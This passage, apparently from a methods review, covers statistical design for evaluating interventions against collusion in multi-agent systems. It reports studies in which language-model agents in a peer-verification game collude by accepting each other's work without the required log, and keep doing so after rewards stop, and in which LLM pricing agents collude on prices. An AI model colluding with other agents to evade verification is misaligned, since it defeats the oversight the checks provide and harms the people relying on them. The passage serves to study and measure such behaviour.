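runs per arm. With a standard deviation of 0.20 in the collusion index, detecting a fall of 0.20 takes 16 runs per arm and detecting a fall of 0.10 takes 64. Pairing the arms by seed can lower these numbers. The value of δ should come from what matters to the owner or regulator, because a lucky pilot exaggerates the effect and so leads to a sample that is too small.

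The researcher also has to set the number of runs in advance. If the intervention has no effect, a researcher who tests after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs per arm, and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, will still get a significant result about 14% of the time.

### Is 100 seeds the minimum?

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) arrived at much larger numbers. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments and treated the results as the true values. For each of several study sizes, they then drew 1,000 artificial studies from these runs and counted how often the bootstrap intervals missed the true values.

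They advise against trusting such intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, although the threshold varied with how they weighted the environments. With equal weights, it is above 100 according to their text but 50 according to the caption of their plot. When they chose weights so that no algorithm could win merely because of the weighting, the intervals were reliable even with quite small samples, but too wide to tell the algorithms apart. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

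Jordan and colleagues corrected for 112 combinations of algorithm and environment, so each confidence interval had to reach far into the tails of the distribution, where a bootstrap from a small sample is least reliable. Testing one intervention in one game is an easier problem, so a hundred seeds is not a general minimum. Their study is still a strong argument against ranking several interventions across a dozen games with five runs of each.

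Results can also vary much less. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) tested four algorithms that learn from fixed datasets and found average variances between seeds of 0.001 to 0.006, or standard deviations of 3 to 8 percentage points in the success rate. With a standard deviation of 5 points, five or six runs per arm would usually be enough to detect a difference of 10 points. These were single agents, which have no partners to adapt to, so multi-agent researchers should measure the spread in their own results before relying on so few runs.

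### What five runs can't show

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated a network of 80 agents whose willingness to cooperate responds to persuasion campaigns. A language model proposes the campaigns, and the intervention is a filter that rejects manipulative ones and limits how strongly the rest affect the agents. They compared the full filter, a simpler filter and no filter on five outcomes, with five seeds per arm.

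On four of the outcomes, including the agents' autonomy and a combined ethics score, every run with the full filter beat every run without one. No clearer result is possible with a test that uses only the ranking of the runs. But ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways if the groups have labels, and two of these separate the groups completely, one in each direction. The smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is therefore

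2/252 = 0.0079.

Comparing three pairs of arms on five outcomes takes 15 tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive. With five runs per arm, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.0079, which the correction raises to 15 × 0.0079 = 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This analysis therefore could not have produced a significant result, whatever the data were.

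de Curtò and de Zarzà acknowledge this and emphasise the size of the effects instead, which is reasonable since the gaps between the arms are several times the spread within them. A *t*-test would probably survive the correction too, but it assumes roughly normal results, which five runs can't confirm. One more seed per arm would have solved the problem, because complete separation of two groups of six gives *p* = 2/924 = 0.0022, or 0.03 after correction. The agents in this simulation follow fixed formulas and don't learn, and each run consults the language model only about ten times, so extra seeds would have cost little. Naming one main comparison in advance would also have worked, since 0.0079 would then have needed no correction.

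### Language-model agents

With language models, a "run" can mean either training a model again or having one trained model attempt the same tasks again. The second takes far less compute, and recent work has measured in detail how much its results vary.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on 500 software problems, using two settings for the randomness of each model's output and two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools). Each of the 12 combinations attempted all the problems ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, while many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points.

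Setting the output randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way a server batches requests can still change a word. In one example, two attempts at the same problem matched for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory, and only the second solved the problem. Such early differences would presumably matter in the peer-verification game too, because each message and note affects what follows.

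Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers come from the planning formula above and apply to a test with 500 problems. Chance affects each score much more on a test with ten games.

Measuring how well a training method works requires repeating the training as well as the test. Two of the three models are Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average and Qwen3-32B solved 23.9%. Each was tested ten times, which leaves little doubt that these two models differ. But DeepSWE-preview is the product of a single training run, and we can't tell from these results how a second run of the same training would have turned out.

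The kind of repetition an evaluator needs depends on the intervention. Garra's damages and Cahyono's deletion of memories do not change the model's weights, so repeated games with the same model are the right way to test them on that model. A claim about language models in general requires tests on several models, and Cahyono's three are a small sample. PROVE changes the weights, so a claim about the method requires repeated training runs as well as repeated games. Even if three out of three training runs succeeded, the method's failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

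Many studies report a single run because training language models is expensive. Sahu and Pandey estimate that if training varied as much in other studies as in theirs, a single-run improvement of the size typical in their field would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. Their test environments are proprietary, so others can't easily check this estimate. PROVE's drop of 64 points is much larger than those typical improvements.

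### Dividing a fixed budget

The variance formula also shows where extra computing time would help most. The table uses the standard deviations from the earlier example and one game per policy on each layout.

| Seeds | Layouts | Games | Standard error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 4.01 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1.12 |
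| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.27 |

Doubling the seeds from 10 to 20 reduces the error much more than doubling the layouts from 20 to 40. With ten seeds, even 1,000 layouts can't bring the error below 1.26. Repeating each game on the same layout helps least, because it reduces only the residual, which contributes 0.02 to the total variance of 2.07. Repetition is useful mainly for estimating a rate for each layout.

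If a program generates the layouts, each policy can have its own. Ten policies with 20 different layouts each play on 200 layouts in all, and the variance becomes

16/10 + (9 + 4)/200 = 1.665,

which lowers the standard error from 1.44 to 1.29 at no extra cost. The treated and untreated runs of a pair should still share their layouts. The drawback is that the researcher can no longer separate a hard layout from a policy that copes badly with it.

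Training usually costs much more than testing. If one training run costs as much as *c* test games, and every game uses a new layout, the best number of games per policy is

√*c* · (standard deviation between games / standard deviation between seeds).

In the example, the standard deviation between games is √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6. If a training run takes as much compute as 2,500 games, each policy should play about 50 × 3.6/4 = 45 games, and the remaining compute should go to more training runs. This rule minimises the error of the average, but detecting rare failures requires more games per policy.

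Sometimes researchers can do only one long training run. Jordan and colleagues suggest using it to answer a smaller question: save the learner partway through, change one thing, train briefly, then return to the saved state. In the price game, a researcher could save the sellers just before prices rise and continue from there many times, with and without the intervention, using new exploratory moves each time. This would show whether the intervention stops these two sellers from colluding. But the copies all share one history, so they count as a single run when the claim is about newly trained sellers.

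## How should the results be reported?

A ± value needs a label, because readers can't otherwise tell whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. For example, a paper might report that agents blocked each other in 56% ± 3 of games. If the 3 is a standard deviation, nearly all training runs had a rate close to 56%. If it is a standard error, single runs could have ranged from 40% to 78%.

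An invented example shows how much depends on such choices. A researcher trains twelve pairs of robots without an intervention and twelve with it, using different seeds for the two arms, and tests every pair in many games. The percentages of games with blocking, in ascending order, are

untreated: 40, 44, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 64, 68, 78

treated: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 93

The averages are 56% and 10%.

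### Four measures of spread

The table gives four measures for the untreated runs, where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* = 12 is the number of runs, and *t* = 2.20 is the usual multiplier for twelve runs.

| Measure | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | *s* | 10.6 points | How much do training runs differ? |
| Standard error | *s*/√*n* | 3.1 points | How much would the average vary between repetitions of the experiment? |
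| 95% confidence interval | mean ± *t* · *s*/√*n* | 49% to 63% | What is the average over all possible runs? |
| 95% prediction interval | mean ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*) | 32% to 80% | What will the next run do? |

With 1,200 runs instead of twelve, the confidence interval would be about 1 point wide, but the prediction interval would still span about 41 points. More runs give a more precise estimate of the average but don't reduce the variation between runs. A regulator who expects hundreds of firms to train their own agents mainly needs the confidence interval, while a warehouse owner who will train once needs the prediction interval, which papers seldom report.

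Both formulas assume roughly normally distributed results, and the treated runs' results are far from normal. Their confidence interval runs from −7% to 27%, although a rate can't be negative. Their prediction interval ends at 70%, but one run reached 93%. In such a case, it is best to list all twelve numbers, which takes up less space than most tables.

### One point for each policy

In the coin study, Altmann and colleagues averaged the number of steps over the nine trained policies for each of the 20 random layouts, then plotted how this average varied across layouts. The plot therefore shows which layouts are hard but not whether any policy did badly.

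Suppose that eight policies saved 5 steps on every layout, and the ninth needed 4 steps more with the intervention than without it. The average saving is

(8 × 5 − 4) / 9 = 4 steps

on every layout. If all nine policies had saved exactly 4 steps, the plot would look the same. Someone who trained one new learner would have a real chance of getting a policy like the ninth, and nothing in the plot would warn them.

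A plot with one point per policy, showing its average saving over the 20 layouts, would reveal the problem, as would a plot of all 180 differences coloured by policy. Averaging over repeated games of the same policy on the same layout is less harmful, because it removes only chance variation within games.

### Four tools for few runs and many environments

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, developed the most widely recommended set of reporting tools. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari video games, then drew small sets of those runs to imitate ordinary studies. Median scores varied so much between the small sets that one algorithm may well be better than another with a higher published score.

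Their first tool is the stratified bootstrap, which produces a confidence interval for a result that combines several environments. With *N* runs in each of *M* environments, it works as follows:

1. In each environment separately, draw *N* of its *N* runs at random with replacement.
2. Compute the summary, such as the mean, from all *M* · *N* drawn results.
3. Repeat this many times (Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000).
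4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the summaries.

Drawing runs separately within each environment keeps every environment in every sample. Ten runs per game gave good confidence intervals for results across the 26 games. For single games, many intervals covered the true mean less than 95% of the time even with 30 runs.

The method fits Atari because researchers train a separate agent for each game. In the coin test, however, the same nine policies played all 20 layouts, and a policy that is bad on one layout is probably bad on others. Drawing separately for each layout removes this correlation and makes the interval too narrow. For the ten policies and 20 layouts in the earlier variance calculation, this method would give a standard error of about 0.32 steps, when the correct value for those layouts is 1.27. The researcher should instead draw whole policies and keep each policy's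 results together.

The second tool is the interquartile mean, which pools the results from all environments, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. In the robot example, this leaves the middle six runs of each arm, which average 55% and 2.5%. A single extreme run has little influence on the interquartile mean, yet it still takes into account the values of half the results, whereas the median depends only on the middle one or two.

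A performance profile shows all the results at once. For every threshold τ, it plots

F(τ) = share of runs with a result above τ,

averaged over environments if there are several. Atari scores are better when they are high, so there the better algorithm has the higher curve. For an unwanted behaviour, the better arm has the lower curve. The table shows four points on each curve in the robot example.

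| Blocking in more than | Untreated runs | Treated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of games | 100% | 8% |
| 50% of games | 67% | 8% |
| 70% of games | 8% | 8% |
| 90% of games | 0% | 8% |

The curves cross because the intervention nearly always helped, but one treated run was worse than every untreated run. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against building a profile from averages over runs. Averaging would hide such a run, just as the coin plot could.

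The last measure, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a randomly chosen treated run does better than a randomly chosen untreated one. To estimate it, the researcher compares every treated run with every untreated run, counting a tie as half a win. Eleven treated runs beat all twelve untreated runs and one beats none, so the estimate is 132/144, or 92%. The estimate is easy to explain to an owner, but it ignores the size of the improvement. It would be 100% if the worst treated run had a blocking rate of 39%, because that run would then beat every untreated run too.

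### Measuring the worst runs

The interquartile mean is a poor main result for an intervention against unwanted behaviour because it discards the worst quarter of runs, which is where a rare failure would be. For the treated robots it is 2.5%, and it would still be 2.5% if the worst run had blocked in 7% of games instead of 93%.

Pooling environments can make this worse. Suppose agents never block each other in eight environments but do so in every game in two others. The two bad environments contribute 20% of the pooled results, all of which fall in the highest quarter that the interquartile mean discards, so the reported blocking rate is zero.

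Agarwal and colleagues designed the measure for a different purpose, which was to compare learning algorithms. In such a comparison, one game with an enormous score can dominate the ordinary mean, so it is sensible to drop that game. They also say that no single measure is sufficient, and suggest the mean of the worst 25% of runs for researchers interested in the hardest tasks.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks. One of them is the conditional value at risk,

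CVaR_ρ(L) = E[L | L ≥ q_ρ(L)],

where L is the harm and q_ρ is the level that a share ρ of the results stay below. With ρ = 0.75, it is the average harm in the worst quarter of runs. In the robot example this is

(64 + 68 + 78) / 3 = 70% without the intervention and

(5 + 6 + 93) / 3 = 35% with it.

The intervention halved blocking in the worst quarter of runs, a much smaller effect than the drop from 55% to 2.5%. With twelve runs, though, each worst-quarter average is based on only three runs. A bootstrap doesn't solve this problem, because about 35% of its samples would omit the run with 93% blocking.

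The worst run in each arm is also worth reporting (78% without the intervention, 93% with it). The worst result tends to get worse as the number of runs grows, so the comparison is fair only if both arms have the same number of runs.

The share of runs above a harm threshold is often the most useful measure, provided the researcher sets the threshold before the test. If the owner can tolerate blocking in 20% of games, all twelve untreated runs are unacceptable, compared with one of the twelve treated runs. This share doesn't distinguish a run with 21% blocking from one with 93%. The average excess over the threshold does, and it falls from 36 percentage points to 6.1. Agarwal and colleagues call the corresponding measure for scores the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score.

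An average over a single run can also obscure very bad results. A policy with a blocking rate of 5% may block occasionally on every floor plan, or in every game on one plan in 20. In the second case, the policy is useless to the owner of that one building, so the report should also include the worst per-environment results.

### Counts, and results that all agree

A share of runs, such as one bad run in twelve, needs an interval made for counts. The exact 95% interval excludes any true rate at which the probability of a count as low as the observed one or lower would be below 2.5%, and any rate at which the probability of a count as high or higher would be below 2.5%. For example, if an event occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in ten runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 2.5% at *p* = 0.31, so the interval for 0 events in 10 runs is 0% to 31%. The earlier bound of 26% for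 ten floor plans is lower because it is one-sided and allows 5% for error in a single direction.

In the two-room test of Altmann and colleagues, all six learners that converged succeeded, which gives an exact interval of 54% to 100% for the success rate. Including the four failed runs gives 6 successes in 10 and an interval of 26% to 88%. This interval is disappointingly wide, but it reflects the uncertainty that remains after ten runs.

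The exact method assumes independent trials. Luo and colleagues found one collusive episode in 100 with their trained model. Treating the episodes as independent would give an upper limit of about 5% for the collusion rate. But the episodes come from only ten games, so the much wider interval calculated earlier for games is a safer basis for claims about new games.

A bootstrap can't measure uncertainty when all results are the same. Luo and colleagues report that "converged" collusion, meaning collusion that takes hold and lasts, occurred in all ten of the untrained model's games and in none of the trained model's. The difference is −100 points on every task sequence, so every resample of the ten sequences also averages −100, and the bootstrap interval runs from −100 to −100. They report no interval for this difference, though they do for the other five in the same table.

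Ten games are too few to justify the certainty that an interval of zero width implies. The drop occurred on 10 of 10 sequences, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100% for the share of sequences on which it would occur. In the worst case, the other 31% would change in the opposite direction, and the reduction would be 69 − 31 = 38 points. Even this cautious estimate is a strong result.

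A milder version of the problem occurs when a few runs agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for learning under safety constraints, trained each method with 20 seeds. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from all 20. A narrow interval from three runs may therefore be due more to luck than to the method.

### Comparing the arms

The main result of an evaluation is a difference, so the most important interval to report is the one for that difference. Two arms can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean there is no effect. Suppose blocking rates of 50% and 40% each have a standard error of 3 points. Their 95% intervals, 44% to 56% and 34% to 46%, overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points, so the 10-point difference has an interval of 1.7 to 18.3 points,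 which excludes zero. If the arms share seeds or layouts, the researcher should compute the interval from the paired differences.

A related mistake is to treat an interval that includes zero as evidence of no effect. In an Atari example from Agarwal and colleagues, the advantage of an algorithm called SPR over one called DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but it was with more. A researcher who stopped at 15 runs and reported "no improvement" would have been wrong.

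This matters most for an intervention's harmful side effects, because the researcher hopes to find none. Luo and colleagues write that training caused "no detectable change" in task success, with an interval of −5.2 to +4.0 points. The statement is accurate, but a smaller experiment would be more likely to miss a real change. Readers want to know how large a loss the data can rule out.

Before the test, the researcher sets an equivalence margin, which is the largest loss that the user of the agents would accept, say 5 points. The intervention passes only if the whole interval lies above −5. The result narrowly fails because the interval extends to −5.2. It would have passed with a margin of 6, so nobody should choose the margin after seeing the interval.

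Researchers also need to fix the confidence level in advance. A common form of equivalence test allows a 5% error rate on each side, and so uses a 90% interval. Assuming a normal distribution, that interval would run from about −4.4 to +3.4, and the same result would pass with a margin of 5. Neither choice of level is wrong, but a researcher who chooses after seeing the result can pick the one that favours the intervention.

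A stricter margin requires more data. With ten task sequences, the standard error of the difference in task success is about 2.3 points. If training does not lower task success, an experiment needs about 38 sequences for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 3 points, at a one-sided error rate of 5%. This is manageable because testing a finished model on more sequences requires no new training.

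### Many outcomes

An evaluation that follows all this advice reports many numbers, and some may look impressive by chance. If an intervention affects none of 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one 95% confidence interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Luo and colleagues report more than 20 intervals for differences. In games where the log can be sent, acceptance without it fell by 14.5 points under their strict check, with an interval from −28.0 to −4.0. A Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons would widen this to roughly −33 to +4, which includes zero. Under the looser check, the drop of 14.0 points has a narrower interval, which would still exclude zero after the same correction. The main effect of 64 points would remain significant after any reasonable correction.

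A researcher who names one main outcome in advance can still report the rest as secondary or exploratory. Leaving out the outcomes on which the intervention failed is worse than reporting them all without correcting for multiple comparisons, because readers who don't see every outcome can't make the correction themselves.

Corrections for multiple comparisons can also hide a real side effect, because they widen every interval and may make the effect look compatible with zero. For possible harms, it is better to show the uncorrected interval as well and to judge it against the margin. Missing a side effect that then reaches the people who use the agents is worse than running another experiment after a false alarm.

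### What earlier surveys found

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. A third of them gave no measure of uncertainty. Many also left out how often, or in how many games, the agents were tested. Reported results for the same algorithm in the same environment differed widely, even between papers that used the same software version and training time.

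Gorsane and colleagues also showed that the choice of environments can easily change a conclusion. In published data from 14 scenarios of a StarCraft combat game, an algorithm called QMIX performed better than one called VDN. When they reanalysed six of these scenarios, two from each level of difficulty, they found no difference in performance. Six was a typical number for papers at the time, so an author who chose scenarios after seeing the results could have supported either conclusion without inventing any data.

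"Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL" recommends ten training runs, with 32 test games after every 10,000 steps of training. Researchers should publish the raw results and report interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals. They should also report the probability of improvement and performance profiles.

The protocol's final score is unsuitable for measuring unwanted behaviour. It comes from taking the best joint policy found during training and testing it in 320 games. In the price game, the policy with the highest return is the one with the highest profit, so this rule would tend to select the most collusive moment of each run. Averaging over checkpoints fixed in advance, as Arslan and colleagues did, avoids this.

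The other is rescaling each environment's results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If blocking rates range from 0% to 2% in one environment and from 0% to 80% in another, rescaling makes a 2-point difference in the first count as much as an 80-point difference in the second. Rates of unwanted behaviour already share a scale and don't need this step. Gorsane and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only cooperative settings, where all agents share one reward.

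Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little improvement. The share of papers reporting the number of test games fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and 20% of the new papers didn't report how they combined their results.

In the survey by Singh and colleagues, 33.8% of the older papers and 31% of the new ones probably omitted a measure of spread. The survey's wording suggests that these papers included one, but the first figure matches the third of papers that, according to Gorsane and colleagues, had none. Both surveys end in 2022 and are better read as a record of past practice than of current practice.

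### A template, filled in for the coin study

The template below covers the learners in the coin test of Altmann and colleagues. "Missing" means the paper doesn't give the information. The intervals for counts are exact 95% intervals calculated from the paper's figures.

| Item | Coin study, learners |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Adds distance to a coin if the other agent stands on the path |
| Unwanted behaviour | One agent follows the other without collecting coins |
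| Threshold for counting a chase | Missing |
| Main outcome | Steps until all coins are gone |
| Outcome and margin fixed in advance | Missing |
| Untreated arm | Same policies on the same layouts |
| Training runs | 10 started, 9 analysed (90%, interval 55% to 99.7%) |
| Rule for excluding runs | Missing; "did not converge properly" |
| Test environments | 20 random layouts, 2 to 12 coins on one quarter circle |
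| Test partners | Learners trained by the same method |
| Layouts with chasing, untreated | 15 of 20 (75%, interval 51% to 91%) |
| Layouts with chasing, treated | Missing |
| Average effect | At least 4 steps fewer |
| Interval for the effect | Missing |
| Effect for each policy | Missing; the plot averages over policies |
| Worst policy and worst layout | Missing |
| Effect on the 5 layouts without chasing | Missing |
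| Code | Published |

Filling most of these gaps would require no new training. The step counts from the 360 combinations of policy, layout and arm are enough to calculate the interval, the effect for each policy, the worst cases and the effect on the five layouts without chasing. Counting chases would mean replaying the games with the stored networks and logging which agent takes each coin. It is too late to set the exclusion rule, the threshold and the margin before seeing the results.

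## Does the suppressed behaviour come back?

Altmann and colleagues scored their robots only while the intervention was running. If someone switched it off, the coin-collecting learners would chase each other as before, because the intervention never changed their networks. Agents that keep learning or keep records are harder to predict. They may resume the unwanted behaviour while the intervention is still in place, or continue to behave well after it ends.

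### Preventing a behaviour and ending it

An intervention that prevents a behaviour from forming may not end it once it has formed, because something other than the original cause may be sustaining it. Cahyono compares this to a magnet, which stays magnetised after the field is gone. In the peer-verification game, a misleading score starts the collusion. If the agents' memory then sustains it, correcting the score will prevent collusion in new pairs but won't end it in existing ones.

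Whether good behaviour outlasts an intervention depends partly on incentives. If a fine has taught robots to keep left in a corridor, the owner can drop it once they all do, because a robot that switches sides would run into the others. But if a subsidy makes two players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each gains by defecting as soon as the subsidy ends. Incentives alone don't determine what learning agents do, though. In the price game, no seller gains by being the only one to move away from the competitive price, yet Q-learners that start from scratch end up at high prices.

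### Why a short test can miss a return

An intervention that only delays collusion can look effective in a short test. Suppose collusion has a 20% chance of starting in each episode, and an intervention lowers this to 5%. After five episodes, collusion has started in 67% of untreated games and 23% of treated ones. After 50 episodes, it has started in practically all untreated games and 92% of treated ones.

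*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that raising the number of language-model sellers from two to five delays the start of collusion and weakens it. In Cahyono's experiments, pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents took an average of six episodes to reach their second collusive episode. When he wiped both agents' memories and left the reward in place, only 2 of 15 pairs got that far again within five episodes. A longer test would probably have found more relapses and made the wipe look less effective, because all 15 task sequences had led to collusion within ten episodes the first time.

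### Saving a pair and resuming it

Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* tests removal directly. Two agents play with the usual reward until both have accepted without the log in two episodes. Cahyono then saves their complete history and resumes play from it under each intervention in turn, usually for five more episodes. He uses 15 saved histories each from GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Including controls and pilots, the study has 1,325 runs.

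The comparison is therefore paired by history, and every arm gets the same upcoming tasks. The arms don't share their random choices, because the models sample new outputs each time.

In one control, the reward continues. In another, fresh pairs play ten episodes without any reward, and none collude. The second control shows that the models follow the rule by default, so any collusion after the reward stops must come from the saved history.

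Cahyono also checked whether the agents merely repeat their earlier verdicts. He cut the histories off before the first collusive episode, when they were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries. In 88 of 90 cases, the agent's next verdict was to accept.

### What ended collusion and what didn't

The table shows the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log after each change.

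| Change to the saved game | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 78 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
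| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward had started the collusion, but ending the reward without telling the agents made almost no difference. Most pairs kept colluding even when each episode opened with a notice that rewards had ended. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

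The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log. If a peer's work is correct with probability *p*, blind acceptance then earns an average of 10*p* − 10 points, which is at most zero, and rejection earns 10(1 − *p*), which is at least zero. The penalty therefore reversed the incentive, yet collusion stayed near its old level unless a message also named the violation. But this arm lasted only four episodes. GPT-6-Luna had needed six to learn to collude, so four may be too few to learn the opposite from a lower score.

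### Reading the sign tests

Cahyono compares arms with a sign test. For each history, he checks which arm had the lower collusion rate, excluding histories where the rates are equal. If the intervention had no effect, either arm would be equally likely to have the lower rate in each remaining history.

With GPT-6-Luna, the notice that rewards had ended lowered collusion in 8 of the 15 histories, with *p* = 0.11. That value corresponds to two histories in which collusion rose and five ties. The probability that ten coin tosses split at least as unevenly as eight to two is

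2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 0.11.

The test does not use the size of the changes, so the average can drop by more than 20 percentage points without the result being statistically significant.

With Gemini, the audit message lowered collusion in three histories, and the other 12 were ties. With only three untied histories, the *p*-value can't be below 2/2³ = 0.25, so this comparison could not have been significant. So few histories showed a difference because Gemini's pairs colluded in every episode of the matching control. The result is weak evidence that the message doesn't work on Gemini, though it plainly didn't end the collusion.

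Cahyono computes the intervals for the collusion rates by bootstrapping over whole histories, which gives little information where the observed rate is zero. The exact 95% interval for 0 of 15 runs extends to 22%, so a memory wipe could still fail in some other histories of the same model.

### A new partner beside an old colluder

When Cahyono replaced one agent and kept the reward in place, the new agent always began by rejecting, so no pair colluded in the first episode. Testing for only one episode would have made the intervention look completely successful. Within five episodes, collusion formed again in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When both agents were new, it formed in 2 of 15 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 4 of 15 with Gemini. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in all 15 runs, whether one or both agents were new.

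The evidence that an old colluder makes a newcomer more likely to collude is clear only with Gemini. Gemini newcomers paired with a colluder accepted in 49% of their verdicts, compared with 22% for agents in new pairs. With GPT-6-Luna the figures were 40% and 31%, and the direction of the difference varied between histories. A GPT-6-Luna newcomer seems to learn mainly from the reward, as any new agent does. Collusion returns sooner because only one of the two agents still has to learn it.

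Bringing in a different model didn't prevent the return either. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs with mixed models.

### Deleting memory and repairing the channel

Wiping all of the agents' memory ended collusion, but deleting only part of it after a silent stop often did not. With GPT-6-Luna, deleting past messages brought the collusion rate to zero, while deleting the private notes left it at 66%. With DeepSeek, the rate stayed at 99% or 100% whichever part Cahyono deleted. A partial deletion that works on one model could therefore fail on another.

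A small follow-up continued five GPT-6-Luna histories for ten episodes after a silent stop. Agents with full memory colluded in 18 of 25 episodes in each half of the follow-up. Agents that remembered only their last five episodes colluded in 6 of 25 episodes in the first half and none in the second, because the rewarded episodes gradually dropped out of their memory. A shorter test would have made the intervention look less effective than it was.

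Cahyono also removed the cause of the problem by lifting the message limit so that agents could send complete logs. He then made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. Former colluders accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories accepted none of it. This is encouraging, and it didn't depend on a monitor catching anyone. But all the work under review was faulty, so the test doesn't show whether the agents would accept correct work once they had the log. Cahyono also didn't restore the limit afterwards to see whether the agents would collude again.

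### How far the result reaches

Cahyono selected histories in which collusion had formed within ten episodes. Pairs that take longer to collude may also stop more easily, so the study may overstate how persistent collusion is. Persistence also depends on the task. In a pilot with database searches instead of code analysis, a notice that rewards had ended nearly stopped GPT-6-Luna's collusion (1 of 25 episodes), although the pilot had only five histories.

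These agents learn only through memory, so wiping it erases everything they learned in the game but leaves a capable model. Doing the same to a Q-learner or a trained robot would mean training it again from scratch, so the study can't show how hard it is to remove collusion from that kind of agent.

Two attempts to repeat the experiment in markets failed because of how collusion was measured. In a version of the price game, Cahyono counted sellers as colluding if their prices lay in a band around the monopoly price. When he replaced both sellers, only 1 of 30 periods met this definition, compared with 30 of 30 when he kept them. But the new sellers had started with prices above the band, near the highest price allowed, so replacing them appeared to end collusion even though customers paid more.

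The other pilot was an auction with five buyers and five sellers. Prices did not change in any arm, even after Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories, because the sellers read past prices in the public record and matched them. Fresh agents did not start out competitive in either market, so he couldn't distinguish persistent collusion from what new agents would do anyway. Running fresh agents first would reveal this problem before the expensive part of an experiment begins.

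### Pricing agents under a penalty

Garra tested only whether the interventions prevented prices from rising. He kept them in place throughout each 300-period run and measured prices over the last 50 periods. He did not introduce an intervention after prices had risen, or withdraw one to see whether prices would rise again.

His damages rule subtracts φ*X* from a seller's profit, where φ is the probability of detection and *X* is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The detection probability depends mainly on how far average prices over the last 25 periods exceeded the competitive level. Each period, *X* falls by 10% and then rises by 15% of the new overcharge, which is the quantity sold times the amount by which the seller's price exceeds the competitive price. The sellers see only their reduced profit, not the rule.

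A longer test would be useful because moderate collusion is still profitable under the formula. In Garra's units, each seller earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price of 1.47. If both hold their price at 1.65, each earns 28.9 and loses about 2.1 of it to damages, which leaves 26.8, about 20% more than they would earn by competing. Garra's sellers averaged a price of 1.51 under the more collusive prompt, so they mostly didn't find this opportunity, but sellers that experiment for longer might.

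The sellers also continued to follow each other's prices. Under that prompt, after allowing for a seller's own previous price, its next price was about 1.7 cents higher without an intervention and 4.3 cents higher with damages when the other seller's price was 10 cents higher. The difference could be due to chance, and Garra cautions that following a rival's price is not necessarily punishment. Still, the damages lowered prices without stopping the sellers from reacting to each other, so prices might rise together again if enforcement ended.

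By contrast, adding a seller that set random prices near the competitive level pushed prices below the competitive level for the enlarged market and reduced the corresponding response to 0.2 cents. Only removing the extra seller would show whether the other two start following each other again.

Each seller's prompt contains the last 100 periods of market history. If enforcement stopped, the sellers would keep reading about penalised profits for another 100 periods, and for longer in the notes they write to themselves. A follow-up of 50 periods, the length of Garra's measurement window, would therefore be too short.

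### Robots that can report each other

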